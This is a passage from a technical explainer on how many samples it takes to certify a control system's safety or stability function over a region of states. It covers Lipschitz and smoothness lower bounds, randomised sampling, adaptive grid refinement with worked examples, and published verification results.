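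The gap between L and L′ matters here because a sample can certify much more if V falls as steeply as L allows. For V(x) = c − L‖x‖, one sample at the origin certifies every state where V is positive, in any dimension. Bachoc and colleagues give a similar example in which two queries suffice, but they remark that it is hard to imagine knowing the exact Lipschitz constant of an otherwise unknown function.

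Adaptive methods also lose much of their advantage on less extreme functions. *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) studies optimisers that draw random candidate points and evaluate only those that, given L, could still beat the best value so far. It proves that these optimisers approach pure random search as the dimension increases. The proof is formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

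### The same bound in optimisation theory

Certifying that V is positive means showing that its minimum is positive, so the lower bound is similar to results in global optimisation. The best known is in Nesterov's textbook on convex optimisation, which Bachoc and colleagues cite. To guarantee a value within m of the minimum for every function with Lipschitz constant L, a method needs at least ⌊L/(2m)⌋^n queries, where the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem assumes the unit cube, distances in the max norm, and a method that uses only function values but can base each query on earlier results. With L = 2 and m = 0.01, the bound is 100^n, or 10^20 queries in ten dimensions.

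Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, states the result for general regions. If C is the covering number at radius m/L, the optimal number of queries is either C − 1 or C. It can be C − 1 because an optimiser must return a point at the end, and the proof counts that point as an extra query. A certifier returns no point, so it needs all C queries.

In the late 1970s, Sukharev had asked more broadly how accurately N values can determine a Lipschitz function everywhere. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) gives the exact answer for L = 1 in the max norm, on a cube whose opposite faces are joined. If N = k^n for a whole number k, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is ½N^(−1/n), and a regular grid achieves it. Setting this error equal to m gives N = (1/2m)^n. Krieg and Ullrich explain the result with a *fooling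 function*, whose value at each state is the distance to the nearest sample. This function and its negative are both zero at every sample, so no method can distinguish them, and the guaranteed error cannot be smaller than the covering radius.

These results belong to *information-based complexity*, a field that counts queries and allows unlimited computation on the answers, so faster computers do not affect its lower bounds. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2012) assumes that a method uses only function values, may choose its queries adaptively, and is judged by its error on the worst function in a class. For problems such as estimating an integral, adaptivity does not reduce the required number of queries if the class is convex and contains −f whenever it contains f. The functions with Lipschitz constant at most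 L form such a class.

An engineer may also want to locate the edge of the safe set. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, study methods that must return a set containing every state where V = 0 and no state where |V| exceeds m. For Lipschitz functions, any deterministic method, adaptive or not, needs on the order of (1/m)^n samples in the worst case. Finding the boundary to a fixed accuracy in V therefore takes as many samples, up to a constant factor, as covering the entire region.

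### Does smoothness help?

The fooling functions above have sharp tips, which a smooth V cannot have. Suppose that V is differentiable, that each query also returns its gradient, and that the gradient has Lipschitz constant β in the Euclidean norm. Then β bounds the curvature of V. If a sample has value m and zero gradient, V at distance r from it is at least

m − βr²/2,

so the sample certifies a ball of radius √(2m/β) instead of m/L. The next table compares the resulting cubic grids for a cube of side 1 with a margin just above 0.1. The last column assumes zero gradient at every sample.

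| State dimension n | Lipschitz bound only, L = 1 | Curvature bound, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.8 million | 729 |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 17 million |
| 24 | 3.6 × 10^33 | 4.7 × 10^18 |

The saving makes an infeasible computation feasible in twelve dimensions, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the dimension n. Dividing the margin m by four multiplies the number of points by about 4^n in the Lipschitz column and about 2^n in the curvature column. The exponent of 1/m has fallen from n to n/2, which is still linear in n.

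No other arrangement of samples can restore more than that. Benning constructs a smooth dip that reaches depth m within a radius of 2√(m/β) and joins a flat surface at its rim. If every query returns the value m and a zero gradient, such a dip fits in any gap of that radius, and the gradients don't help locate it. This radius is √2 times √(2m/β), because a function that must level out at the surrounding samples cannot fall as far as it could from one sample alone. Several samples together can therefore certify more than the union of their separate balls, which never happens with a Lipschitz bound alone.

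The curvature bound may also not exist. A network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is piecewise linear. Its gradient generally jumps where two pieces meet, so no finite β holds across the join. The true safety value often has similar kinks because it is the minimum of a quantity over time.

Bounds on higher derivatives reduce the exponent further. According to Benning, if the r-th derivatives are at most L, global optimisation takes on the order of (L/m)^(n/r) queries. The constant in front also depends on n and r, so setting r = n doesn't necessarily remove the exponential growth. Hinrichs and colleagues point out the same problem in a classical bound for estimating integrals. They prove that for any fixed r, if all partial derivatives up to order r are at most 1, the number of function values needed still grows faster than exponentially,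 at least like n^(n/(2r+3)). The same applies to certification, since a hidden function with a large integral must also be large somewhere.

Even infinitely smooth functions can require exponentially many samples. Krieg and Ullrich report a 2009 theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about functions on the n-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in absolute value. Approximating these functions everywhere with any error below 1 requires at least 2^⌊n/2⌋ function values. When n is even, the coordinates can be added in pairs, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄ and so on. The products of different subsets of these sums, counting the empty product as 1, span a space of functions with 2^(n/2) dimensions. Requiring a function to be zero at a sample imposes one linear equation, so with fewer samples than dimensions, some nonzero function f in the space is zero at all of them. No derivative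 of f exceeds the maximum absolute value of f itself, so scaling f to make that maximum 1 satisfies every bound on the derivatives. For any margin m below 1, either m + f or m − f is negative somewhere, although both equal m at every sample.

If each query also returns the gradient, it imposes n + 1 equations instead of one, which divides the bound by n + 1. In twelve dimensions, the bound for values alone is only 64 samples, so it does not rule out a practical certificate for someone who can bound all the derivatives of V. In a hundred dimensions, the same bound is about 10^15 samples.

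### Do random samples help?

Choosing samples at random barely reduces the number needed, even though the opponent can no longer predict where the gaps will be. In the max-norm example, the cube has room for 5^n separate dips of radius m/L, centred on five evenly spaced positions along each axis. N samples can hit at most N of these dips, so at least one dip is hit with probability at most N/5^n. If V dips to zero there, a method that certifies whenever all its samples return m will be wrong with probability at least 1 − N/5^n. To keep this below 5%, N must be at least 95% of 5^n, or 232 million in twelve dimensions. Accepting a 5% risk of a false certificate therefore reduces the number of samples needed by at most 5%. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) uses a similar construction, with a constant function and a hidden bump, to bound what any optimisation algorithm can achieve.

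Random sampling needs few points when the claim is weaker. If V is positive at 299 states drawn independently and uniformly from the region, then with 95% confidence it is positive on at least 99% of the region by volume, regardless of dimension. But the remaining 1% can be a serious gap in high dimensions. A cube with 1% of the volume of the unit cube has side 0.1 in the plane and side 0.68 in twelve dimensions, so in twelve dimensions the unsafe states could span about two thirds of the range of every coordinate.

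The average value of V is also easy to estimate from random points. For functions with L = 1 in the max norm, *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) gives the smallest error that can be guaranteed with N fixed points as n/(2n + 2) · N^(−1/n). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 in twelve dimensions therefore takes about 380 billion points. With random points, the typical error is at most the standard deviation of V divided by √N. Since V varies by at most 1 over the cube, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so 100 random points give a typical error of at most 0.05. But a proof at every state depends on the minimum of V, which can be negative even when the average is high. Krieg and Ullrich report that for approximation at every state, randomisation does not remove the exponential growth, even for the infinitely smooth functions above.

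### What does the lower bound leave open?

The opponent's strategy works only if the method uses no information about V beyond its values and L. A method that also uses a network's weights can need fewer samples. For example, if the last layer of a network has zero weights and a bias of 0.11, the network's output is 0.11 everywhere, and the method can prove this from the layer's parameters without any samples. A black-box method would need a full cover to certify the same network.

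Knowing the system's structure can also rule out the hidden dips. Suppose V is a sum of n functions, each depending on a single coordinate. Lowering V at one state then means lowering at least one of these functions, which also lowers V at every other state with the same value of that coordinate. The opponent can no longer confine a dip to a small ball, and samples along n lines parallel to the axes determine V everywhere up to a controlled error. Krieg and Ullrich list sums of functions of a few variables among the classes for which mean-square approximation avoids exponential growth. The sampling argument does not show whether a real machine has such structure, which depends on the machine's dynamics.

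Finally, the function may be easier than the worst case. For estimating integrals, *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) finds that exponential growth occurs roughly when the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is of order 1/√n or larger. Certification has a similar threshold. Every state in the unit cube lies within √n/2 of the centre, so one sample there with value m certifies the whole cube if L is below 2m/√n. With m = 0.1 and n = 12, L must be below 0.058, and few safety values vary so little. More often, V is small only near the edge of the safe set, and an adaptive method can concentrate its samples there.

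## How does adaptive grid refinement work?

Adaptive refinement starts with a coarse grid and splits only the cells where the samples are inconclusive. Cells stay large where V is far from zero and become small near the edge of the safe set. Every accepted cell must still satisfy the inequality from the first section, so the guarantee is as strong as a uniform cover's.

### The algorithm

A cell is a box with a centre c. Its radius r is the largest distance from c to any state in the cell, in the norm that L refers to. In the max norm, r is half the longest side. One value at the centre bounds V on the whole cell:

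V(c) − Lr ≤ V(x) ≤ V(c) + Lr.

The algorithm begins with a list of coarse cells that cover the region, and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a cell from the list and sample V at its centre.
2. If V(c) > Lr, accept the cell. V is positive everywhere in it.
3. If V(c) ≤ −Lr, reject the cell. V is zero or negative everywhere in it.
4. Otherwise, if r is above a chosen minimum, split the cell into smaller ones that cover it and add them to the list.
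5. If r has reached the minimum, set the cell aside as unclassified.

This version maps which parts of the region are safe. An engineer who needs the whole region certified can stop at the first centre with V(c) ≤ 0, since certification is then impossible.

### Why the result is sound at every stage

**Proposition.** At every stage, V is positive on the accepted cells and zero or negative on the rejected ones. The accepted, rejected, unclassified and waiting cells together cover the region.

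**Proof.** The first claim follows from the bounds on V. The second holds at the start because the coarse grid covers the region. It remains true because accepting, rejecting or setting aside a cell does not change which states the cells cover, and splitting a cell replaces it with smaller cells that cover it.

The decision on each cell depends only on its centre value and radius, so a decided cell never needs another check. The engineer can therefore stop at any time and keep the accepted cells. If the list runs out and every cell was accepted, V is positive on the whole region.

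Without a minimum cell size, the algorithm may never finish, because if V changes sign in the region, some cell will contain both positive and negative values however small the cells become. If V is at least m > 0 on the whole region, though, every cell with a radius below m/L passes, so the splitting stops even without a minimum size.

Treating unclassified cells as unsafe makes the certified set smaller than necessary but keeps unsafe points out of it. V lies between −2Lr and 2Lr throughout an unclassified cell. Even one such cell means that the region's margin is at most Lr, because V is at most Lr at the cell's centre.

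Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, prove a result of this kind for barrier conditions. Their algorithm checks whether a controller with limited inputs can satisfy several conditions at once. At each sampled state, it finds the control that maximizes the smallest slack and computes a cube around the state in which the same control still works. If the cube doesn't fill the cell, the algorithm refines the grid in the rest of the cell. With a minimum cell size, it always stops with one of three answers: the conditions are compatible, they are incompatible, or the slack available everywhere is at most a stated number.

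Tan and Dimarogonas tested the algorithm on a two-dimensional region between two ellipses, with each control limited to between −3 and 3. None of the 200 initial squares, with sides of 0.25, passed. The next round had 4,869 squares a quarter as wide, of which 3,204 passed. The algorithm refined the other 1,665 once more, and all the resulting squares passed. The run took 169 seconds on a laptop. When they stopped the algorithm after two rounds, it gave an upper bound of 0.65 on the slack available everywhere. This bound is correct but loose, since the best slack at one state is only 0.5. With the controls limited to between −2 and 2, the algorithm found a state in the first round where the best slack was −0.36, which proved the conditions incompatible.

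Each finer grid is centred on the old sample, which puts five points along each axis instead of four. The second round therefore had more squares than the 3,200 that would have come from cutting each of the 200 squares into 16. The outermost squares stick out of the old cell and overlap with those of neighbouring cells. The overlap doesn't affect soundness, but it would add more computation in higher dimensions.

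### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the region is the square from 0 to 4 on both axes, and V(x, y) = x + 0.5y − 1.2. The engineer doesn't know this formula, but can sample values and knows that L = 2 is a valid Lipschitz constant in the max norm, though the smallest valid constant is 1.5. The first grid has four squares with radius 1, and each split divides a square into four equal squares.

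The four centres have values of 0.3 at (1, 1), 1.3 at (1, 3), 2.3 at (3, 1) and 3.3 at (3, 3). The threshold Lr is 2, so only the two squares on the right pass.

Splitting the left squares gives eight squares with radius 0.5 and a threshold of 1. Four pass, with values of 1.05, 1.05, 1.55 and 2.05. The other four have values of −0.45, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.55, all above −1, so the algorithm splits them again.

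The second round of splitting gives 16 squares with a threshold of 0.5. Four pass, and the algorithm rejects two because their values are below −0.5. The remaining ten have values between −0.325 and 0.425.

| Stage | Radius | Threshold Lr | Cells tested | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After one round of splitting | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
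| After two rounds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

If the engineer stops here, the accepted squares cover an area of 13 out of 16, while V is positive on an area of 14.56. Seven of the ten unclassified squares contain part of the line where V = 0, so no valid method could accept or reject them whole. In the other three, V is positive everywhere, with a minimum of 0.05. They remain unclassified because L = 2 allows V to fall by 0.5 from a centre value of 0.425. With L = 1.5, they would be accepted. The algorithm used 28 samples, while a uniform grid of the smallest squares would have used 64.

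### Violations that no refinement can repair

For a plain safety value V, a cell with centre c can fail because it is too large or because V(c) ≤ 0. Badings and colleagues call the second case a *hard violation*. The first grid in the example has no hard violation, but the next one does, at (0.5, 0.5), where V = −0.45. This proves that the whole square cannot be certified.

This distinction saves a lot of work when the function is a neural network still in training. Badings and colleagues alternate between training a certificate and trying to verify it. The verifier splits the failing cells and checks only the new ones. If it finds a hard violation, the current certificate cannot be valid, so it stops refining and returns all the failing points to the training procedure as counterexamples.

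The absence of hard violations doesn't by itself prove that the set is safe. In the example, all four centres of the first grid have positive values, but V is −1.2 at the corner (0, 0). If the sampled value is only a lower bound, such as one from a simulated trajectory, a hard violation means that splitting the cell won't help with that policy and that bound, but the state at the centre may still be safe.

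### How to split a cell

The table compares three ways to split a cube, with radii in the max norm.

| Split | Children | Children at n = 6 | Radius of each child | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis in half | 2 | 2 | r, falling to r/2 after n splits | 2 |
| Every axis in half | 2^n | 64 | r/2 | 2^n |
| Every axis in thirds | 3^n | 729 | r/3 | 3^n − 1 |

Splitting a cell into thirds along each dimension, instead of halves, saves one sample because the middle child has the same centre as its parent. In high dimensions, this saving matters less than the larger reduction in cell width. If a cell barely fails, halving makes its children up to twice as narrow as necessary, and splitting into thirds makes them up to three times as narrow. In six dimensions, this can mean up to 64 times as many cells as necessary with halves and 729 times as many with thirds. But thirds need fewer rounds,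 which helps if a graphics processor can test thousands of cells in parallel.

Halving one axis does not reduce the max-norm radius of a cube, since the other sides are as long as before. The two children still have new centres, and one of them may have a high enough value to pass. The main advantage comes when V is steeper along some axes than others. If Lᵢ bounds the slope of V along axis i, and the cell extends ηᵢ from its centre along that axis, then V differs from its centre value by at most

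L₁η₁ + L₂η₂ + … + L_nη_n.

Splitting the axis with the largest Lᵢηᵢ reduces this bound the most. For a function that depends on only two of six coordinates, this rule never splits the other four. Halving the two relevant axes produces four cells, whereas halving all six produces 64. Splitting the longest side follows the same rule but assumes all the slopes are equal.

The size of the violation can also determine how finely to split. A cell with centre value V(c) > 0 would have passed with any radius below V(c)/L, so a method can go straight to about that size instead of halving repeatedly. Badings and colleagues do this for a condition in which a certificate W has to fall in expectation. (In their convention, low values of W are safe.) Let E be the expected next value at the sampled state (more precisely, the logarithm of an expected exponential), K a Lipschitz constant for how it varies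 with the state, and W_low a lower bound on W in the cell. A cell of size τ passes if E < W_low − τK. If it fails, the suggested new size is

λ = max{0.8·(W(c) − E)/K, (W_low − E)/K}.

The second term is the size at which the sampled state would pass with the present W_low. The first term accounts for the expected rise in W_low towards W(c) as the cell shrinks, and the factor of 0.8 allows for worse values at neighbouring states. The new size is the larger of λ and Cτ, where C is a fixed factor between 0 and 1. This lower limit matters when a value is close to zero. In the worked example, the analogous size 0.8·V(c)/L is 0.22 for the squares with a value of 0.55, down from 0.5. For the square with a value of 0.05, it is 0.02, which would create 625 new squares at once.

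### Bounding a value that nobody can sample

So far, we have assumed that the engineer can sample V(c), but the true safety value is rarely available, and standard grid solvers don't bound their error. In *Computing Sound Lower and Upper Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) instead compute lower and upper bounds on the true value for each cell. These bounds hold at every state in the cell.

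Their systems move in discrete time steps and have to reach a target without entering a forbidden state. Let l be positive at permitted states, as before, and let p be positive inside the target. Both functions have known Lipschitz constants, so their values at a cell's centre bound them above and below throughout the cell. The dynamics also have a known Lipschitz constant L_f, so after one step under a given control, every state from a cell with max-norm radius r lands in a box of radius L_f·r around the simulated successor of the cell's centre. The algorithm lists every cell that this box touches as a possible successor.

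The lower bound for a cell s then satisfies

low(s) = max over controls of min{l_low(s), max{p_low(s), γ · min over successors s′ of low(s′)}},

where γ ≤ 1 is a discount factor. The inner minimum assumes that the system always lands in the worst possible successor. The upper bound uses the upper bounds on l and p, and assumes the best successor. The algorithm starts with the bounds on l and applies these equations repeatedly, a procedure called *value iteration*. If low(s) > 0, every state in the cell can reach the target safely. If the upper bound is zero or less, none can. Otherwise the cell is unclassified.

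Value iteration approaches its limit from above, so the upper bound is valid whenever the iteration stops, but the lower bound needs a correction. If δ ≤ 0 is the largest drop in any cell during the last iteration, the algorithm adds γδ/(1 − γ) to every lower bound. With γ = 0.96 and δ = −0.001, this subtracts 0.024. The correction grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so with γ = 1 the iteration must run until the values stop changing. Tabbara and colleagues show that this takes finitely many steps.

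For reach-avoid problems with γ = 1, the equation can also have several solutions, and the iteration finds the largest. For example, a system that never moves, with l = 1 and p = −1, never reaches the target, so its true value is −1. But the iteration starts at 1 and stays there, since min{1, max{−1, 1}} = 1. A positive lower bound with γ = 1 therefore proves only that the system can either reach the target safely or stay safe forever. With γ < 1, the iteration for this example falls to zero, and the corrected bound is never positive.

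For avoidance alone, γ = 1 is the right choice. Discounting would drive the value of every safe state to zero. The correction would then make the lower bound negative, so the algorithm could not certify any state.

The refinement step splits each unclassified cell in half along its longest side. The bounds for a cell depend on those of its successors, so the algorithm has to recompute the whole grid after each round of splitting. The implementation splits all the unclassified cells at once to limit the number of recomputations.

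Tabbara and colleagues ran two tests with n = 3. The first used a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and controls only its rate of turn. Its state is its position in two coordinates and its heading. The car had to avoid a disc of radius 1.3 and reach one of radius 0.5. In the second test, an aircraft had to evade a pursuer, and the state was their relative position and heading. The plots show up to 14 rounds of refinement for the car and 10 for the aircraft. A car cell left unclassified in all 14 rounds ends up 16 to 32 times narrower along each axis. The number of cells grew exponentially with the number of rounds, and the time per round rose almost in proportion to the number of cells. A round can at most double the number of cells, and only if every cell is unclassified.

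The published comparison with other tools runs the algorithm without refinement on the Dubins car. Its settings include a resolution ε, which is half the width of a cell, and a time step t.

| Method | Settings | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided bounds, no refinement | ε = 0.025, t = 0.3, γ = 1 | 2,529 s |
| Two-sided bounds, no refinement | ε = 0.025, t = 0.3, γ = 0.96 | 6,105 s |
| Standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver | ε = 0.025, t = 0.3, horizon of 25 s | 8,046 s |
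| ROCS 2.0 | minimum ε = 0.025, t = 0.3 | 13.4 s |
| ROCS 2.0 | minimum ε = 0.005, t = 0.1 | 11,941 s |

With γ = 1, the new algorithm took less than a third of the standard solver's time and also gave guaranteed bounds. On a coarse grid, the standard solver's errors led it to mark some states as able to reach the target safely, but it excluded those states on a finer grid. In its faster setting, ROCS 2.0, another tool with formal guarantees, was almost 190 times as fast as the new algorithm. Tabbara and colleagues report that their method, even without refinement, certified a larger set than either ROCS run.

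These runtimes are only a rough guide to the methods because the new algorithm is in Python, ROCS is in C++ and the standard solver is in MATLAB. The standard solver also works in continuous time over a finite horizon. The paper's text suggests a time step of 0.3 for the slower ROCS run, although the caption gives 0.1. In the ROCS runs, the car moves in a straight line during each step, which at t = 0.3 can shift it by about 0.045 units, almost the width of a cell. The certified sets may therefore differ in size partly because the models differ. The set for γ = 0.96 looked similar to the one for γ = 1, so the non-uniqueness at γ = 1 probably had little effect here.

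The guarantees also don't fully apply to a car that moves and steers continuously. The lower bound is valid for any finite selection of controls, but the upper bound is valid only if the selection includes every control the system has. The test used turn rates of −1, 0 and 1, while the model allows any rate from −1 to 1. The rejected cells are therefore shown to be unsafe only for a car limited to those three rates, and a car with finer steering might still succeed from them. The constraints also apply only at the time steps, so a car that is outside the forbidden disc at two successive steps could cut up to about 0.02 units into it between them.

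### A grid that grows coarser away from rest

Refinement needs fewer rounds if the first grid already has roughly the right cell sizes. This is possible for stability because the slack always shrinks towards the resting state, so the grid can start with smaller cells there. *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada, 2026) uses such a grid. It also avoids the search for a Lyapunov function, because the distance from the resting state can serve as a *recurrent* Lyapunov function. Unlike a classical Lyapunov function, a recurrent one may rise for a while, as long as it is low enough again within a time limit T.

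Put the resting state at zero, and let x(t) be the state that a simulation from x reaches after time t. The test certifies the ball of radius r around x if, for some t up to T,

e^(αt)·(‖x(t)‖ + r·e^(Lt)) ≤ ‖x‖ − r,

where α is the required rate of decay. Here L bounds how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate, so r·e^(Lt) is the largest possible distance between x(t) and a trajectory that started elsewhere in the ball. The right-hand side is the smallest distance from rest at which a trajectory in the ball can start. If the inequality holds, all these trajectories have moved closer to rest at time t by at least the factor e^(−αt). They must also be back inside the region under study at that time, which follows automatically if the region is a ball around the resting state in the same norm.

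The right-hand side must be positive, so r must be smaller than ‖x‖. Cells near the resting state must therefore be small, but those farther out can be larger. The first grid leaves out a small cube around the resting state and surrounds it with 3^n − 1 cubes of the same size. Together they form a cube three times as wide, which the next layer surrounds in the same way. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the region's width. In the paper's three-dimensional tests, the region extends 0.7 from rest along each axis and the excluded ball has a radius of 0.01. Five layers, with 130 cubes in total, cover this region, while a uniform grid of the smallest cubes would need about 1.8 million.

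Siegelmann and colleagues prove that, if the system converges exponentially at a rate λ > α, the number of simulations needed is at most a constant times log(R/ρ), where R is the radius of the region and ρ is the radius of the excluded ball. But the constant grows exponentially with n. Even in the most favourable limit it is proportional to n·9^n, and it becomes much larger as α approaches λ.

Two algorithms split each cell that fails the test into 3^n smaller ones, but for different purposes. One looks for the fastest decay rate that holds throughout a fixed region. For each cell, it computes the rate certified for the whole cell and the rate at the centre. Splitting can never raise the certified rate above the rate at the centre, so this comparison serves the same purpose as the hard-violation test. The algorithm splits the worst cells until the two rates are close.

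Siegelmann and colleagues compared this algorithm with SOSTOOLS on six systems with random quadratic terms. SOSTOOLS searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions by convex optimisation. Their algorithm certified a faster decay rate on every system. In two dimensions it was slower, taking 8 to 103 seconds against about one second for SOSTOOLS. In three dimensions it took 50 to 131 seconds, against 55 to 633 for SOSTOOLS. The largest difference was on the most nonlinear three-dimensional system, where it certified a rate of 0.289 in 131 seconds and SOSTOOLS certified 0.213 in 633 seconds.

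The other algorithm fixes the decay rate and looks for the largest region where it holds. It first collects every cell that passes the decay test, splitting those that fail up to a set depth. A second pass removes cells whose trajectories do not return to the collected region. One such pass may not be enough for a strict proof, because trajectories from a remaining cell may return to a removed one. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing would fix this.

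The test system was a set of Kuramoto oscillators, a standard model of coupled oscillators that synchronize, with state dimensions from 2 to 6 and up to six rounds of splitting. In the two-dimensional case, L was about 13.3 and the time limit T was 1.25, so the bound on the distance between neighbouring trajectories grows by a factor of about 17 million over the full time limit. A cell of useful size can therefore pass only if its trajectories move closer to rest within a small fraction of that time. In six dimensions, each failed cell adds 729 new cells to the list.

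## How many samples does adaptive refinement save?

Adaptive refinement saves roughly one dimension's worth of samples. A uniform cover with k cells along each axis needs k^n cells in total, where n is the state dimension. A refined cover needs on the order of k^(n−1), provided V rises steadily from the edge of the safe set. Saving a factor of k can make a large difference, but the count still grows exponentially with n.

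### Why the cost gathers near the boundary

A sample with value V certifies a ball of radius V/L, so cells can be wide where V is large. Suppose V rises at a steady rate from zero at the boundary. The states with values between t and 2t then form a shell whose volume is proportional to t. Cells in this shell can be about t/L wide, so filling it takes a number of cells proportional to

t/(t/L)^n = L^n/t^(n−1).

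Halving t multiplies this number by 2^(n−1). In six dimensions, each shell needs 32 times as many cells as the next one farther in, so the outermost shell holds about 97% of all the cells. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how close to the boundary the engineer wants to certify. A uniform grid needs more cells because it uses the outermost shell's cell size everywhere.

### A worked example

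Let V(x) = x₁ on the unit cube, with distances in the max norm. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the engineer knows only that L = 2 is a valid upper bound. The engineer wants to certify every state with x₁ ≥ 0.01. The counts below treat a tie as a pass to keep the numbers round.

A cell of radius r whose lower face lies at x₁ = t has the value t + r at its centre. It passes if t + r ≥ 2r, which means r ≤ t. Cells that start at x₁ = 0.01 can therefore be at most 0.02 wide. A uniform grid needs that width everywhere, so it has 50 cells per axis and about 50^n in total.

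The widest passing cell that starts at t ends at 3t, so the next layer can have cells three times as wide.

| Range of x₁ | Cell width | Cells in the layer | At n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | 50^(n−1) | 312.5 million |
| 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.06 | 17^(n−1) | 1.4 million |
| 0.09 to 0.27 | 0.18 | 6^(n−1) | 7,776 |
| 0.27 to 0.81 | 0.54 | 2^(n−1) | 32 |
| 0.81 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is close to 50^(n−1), and no black-box method that relies on L = 2 can use fewer than 50^(n−1) samples. A sample at x₁ = c certifies a ball of radius c/2, so it reaches the face x₁ = 0.01 only if c − 0.01 ≤ c/2. This limits c to at most 0.02 and the radius to at most 0.01. Covering the face takes 50^(n−1) balls of that size.

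These layers were easy to place because the formula for V is known, but the splitting algorithm of the previous section has to find them by trial. The next table includes the total number of samples the algorithm uses when it starts from a single cell and halves each failing cell along every axis.

| State dimension n | Uniform grid | Tripling layers | Halving every axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 76 | 253 |
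| 3 | 125,000 | 2,830 | 10,921 |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 314 million | 2.2 billion |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |

The layers save a factor of 33 in two dimensions and about 50 in six or more. Halving saves a factor of 10 at n = 2 but only 1.7 at n = 12. Repeated halving cannot produce cells of width 1/50, so the algorithm goes from 1/32, which fails, to 1/64, which uses 1.28 times as many cells per axis as necessary. By 15 dimensions, this excess cancels the entire saving from halving. The comparison slightly favours the uniform grid, because it assumes the grid has the ideal spacing, which an engineer who doesn't know the margin in advance would have to guess.

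With the exact constant L = 1, the fine layer disappears. One sample at (0.505, 0.5, …, 0.5) certifies a ball of radius 0.505, which contains the whole target region in any dimension. For L above 1, the cells at the edge of the region can be 0.02/(L − 1) wide. With L = 1.1, they can be 0.2 wide, and 5^(n−1) + 1 samples are enough. The slack in L creates the fine layer, because the engineer has to allow for V falling more steeply than it ever does. Most functions leave such slack even when L is exact, since L is the steepest slope of V and V is usually flatter along most of the boundary.

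### An integral that estimates the count

For a general V, we can estimate the count by adding up what each part of the region needs. A sample at x certifies a ball of volume v_n(V(x)/L)^n, where v_n is now the volume of the unit ball in the chosen norm (2^n in the max norm). A small piece of the region with volume dx needs about dx divided by that volume. Summing over the region gives 1/v_n times

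∫ (L/V(x))^n dx.

This estimate is correct only up to factors exponential in n, and even that requires a condition. For an upper bound, we can add samples one at a time so that the balls of radius V(c)/(4L) around each sample c do not overlap, stopping when no further ball fits. Because V changes by at most L per unit of distance, every state then lies within two thirds of V(c)/L of some sample c, so the samples certify the region. Inside each small ball, V is at most 5/4 of V(c), so the ball contributes at least v_n/5^n to the integral. The number of samples is therefore at most 5^n/v_n times the integral, if we ignore small balls that extend outside the region.

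For a lower bound, let L′ be the true Lipschitz constant of V. Within distance V(c)/L of a sample c, V is at least (1 − L′/L)·V(c), so a single ball contributes at most v_n/(1 − L′/L)^n. Every cover therefore needs at least

(1 − L′/L)^n/v_n · ∫ (L/V(x))^n dx

samples. If L′ = L, this bound is zero, and it has to be. One sample was enough for V = x₁ with L = 1, although the integral is then about 100^(n−1)/(n−1). The condition that rescues the estimate is to use only a fixed fraction of each ball. If the engineer relies on half the radius, V stays above V(c)/2 throughout the ball, whatever L′ is, and the cover needs at least 1/v_n times the integral.

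In the worked example with L = 2 and n = 6, the integral is 1.28 × 10^11. The two bounds place the sample count between 31 million and about 31 trillion, and the layers used 314 million. At a fixed n, the integral is a good guide to how the count grows as the margin shrinks, but it estimates the count itself poorly.

In their work on optimisation with error certificates, Bachoc and colleagues prove a similar result for adaptive algorithms. To certify V, such an algorithm maximises −V to an accuracy of about m, the minimum of V, and the integral in their bounds becomes ∫ dx/V(x)^n. The theorem covers every function whose Lipschitz constant is strictly below the known L, on any region without isolated points or infinitely sharp spikes. The smallest possible number of queries lies between two multiples of the integral. The lower multiple contains the factor (1 − L′/L)^n, as above, and a logarithm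 of the accuracy.

The upper bound comes from a practical algorithm that always splits the cell where the function could still be highest. Its running time for N queries is of order N log N, excluding the function evaluations. In 1991, Hansen, Jaumard and Lu proved an upper bound of this form in one dimension and judged that extending it to several "appears to be difficult". Bachoc and colleagues proved the extension, but in the step that introduces the integral, the explicit constants for the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at least 128^n. At n = 6 that factor is more than four trillion, which makes the theorem unsuitable for planning a sample budget.

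### How many cells touch the boundary?

Often the engineer has no target region and wants to map the safe set, so the refinement has to follow the surface where V = 0. Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell count the cells this takes in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025). They assume that V is Lipschitz and that the band of states with |V| ≤ a has volume at most κa, for some constant κ and all small a. Then the number of cells of width h that touch the surface is at most a constant times h^(−(n−1)).

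The same argument counts the cells that a refinement algorithm cannot decide. In the max norm, |V| is at most Lh throughout an undecided cell of width h, so all such cells lie in a band of volume at most κLh. Each has volume h^n, so there are at most

κLh/h^n = κL·h^(−(n−1))

of them. Each round of halving can multiply this limit by 2^(n−1), where a uniform grid would multiply its count by 2^n.

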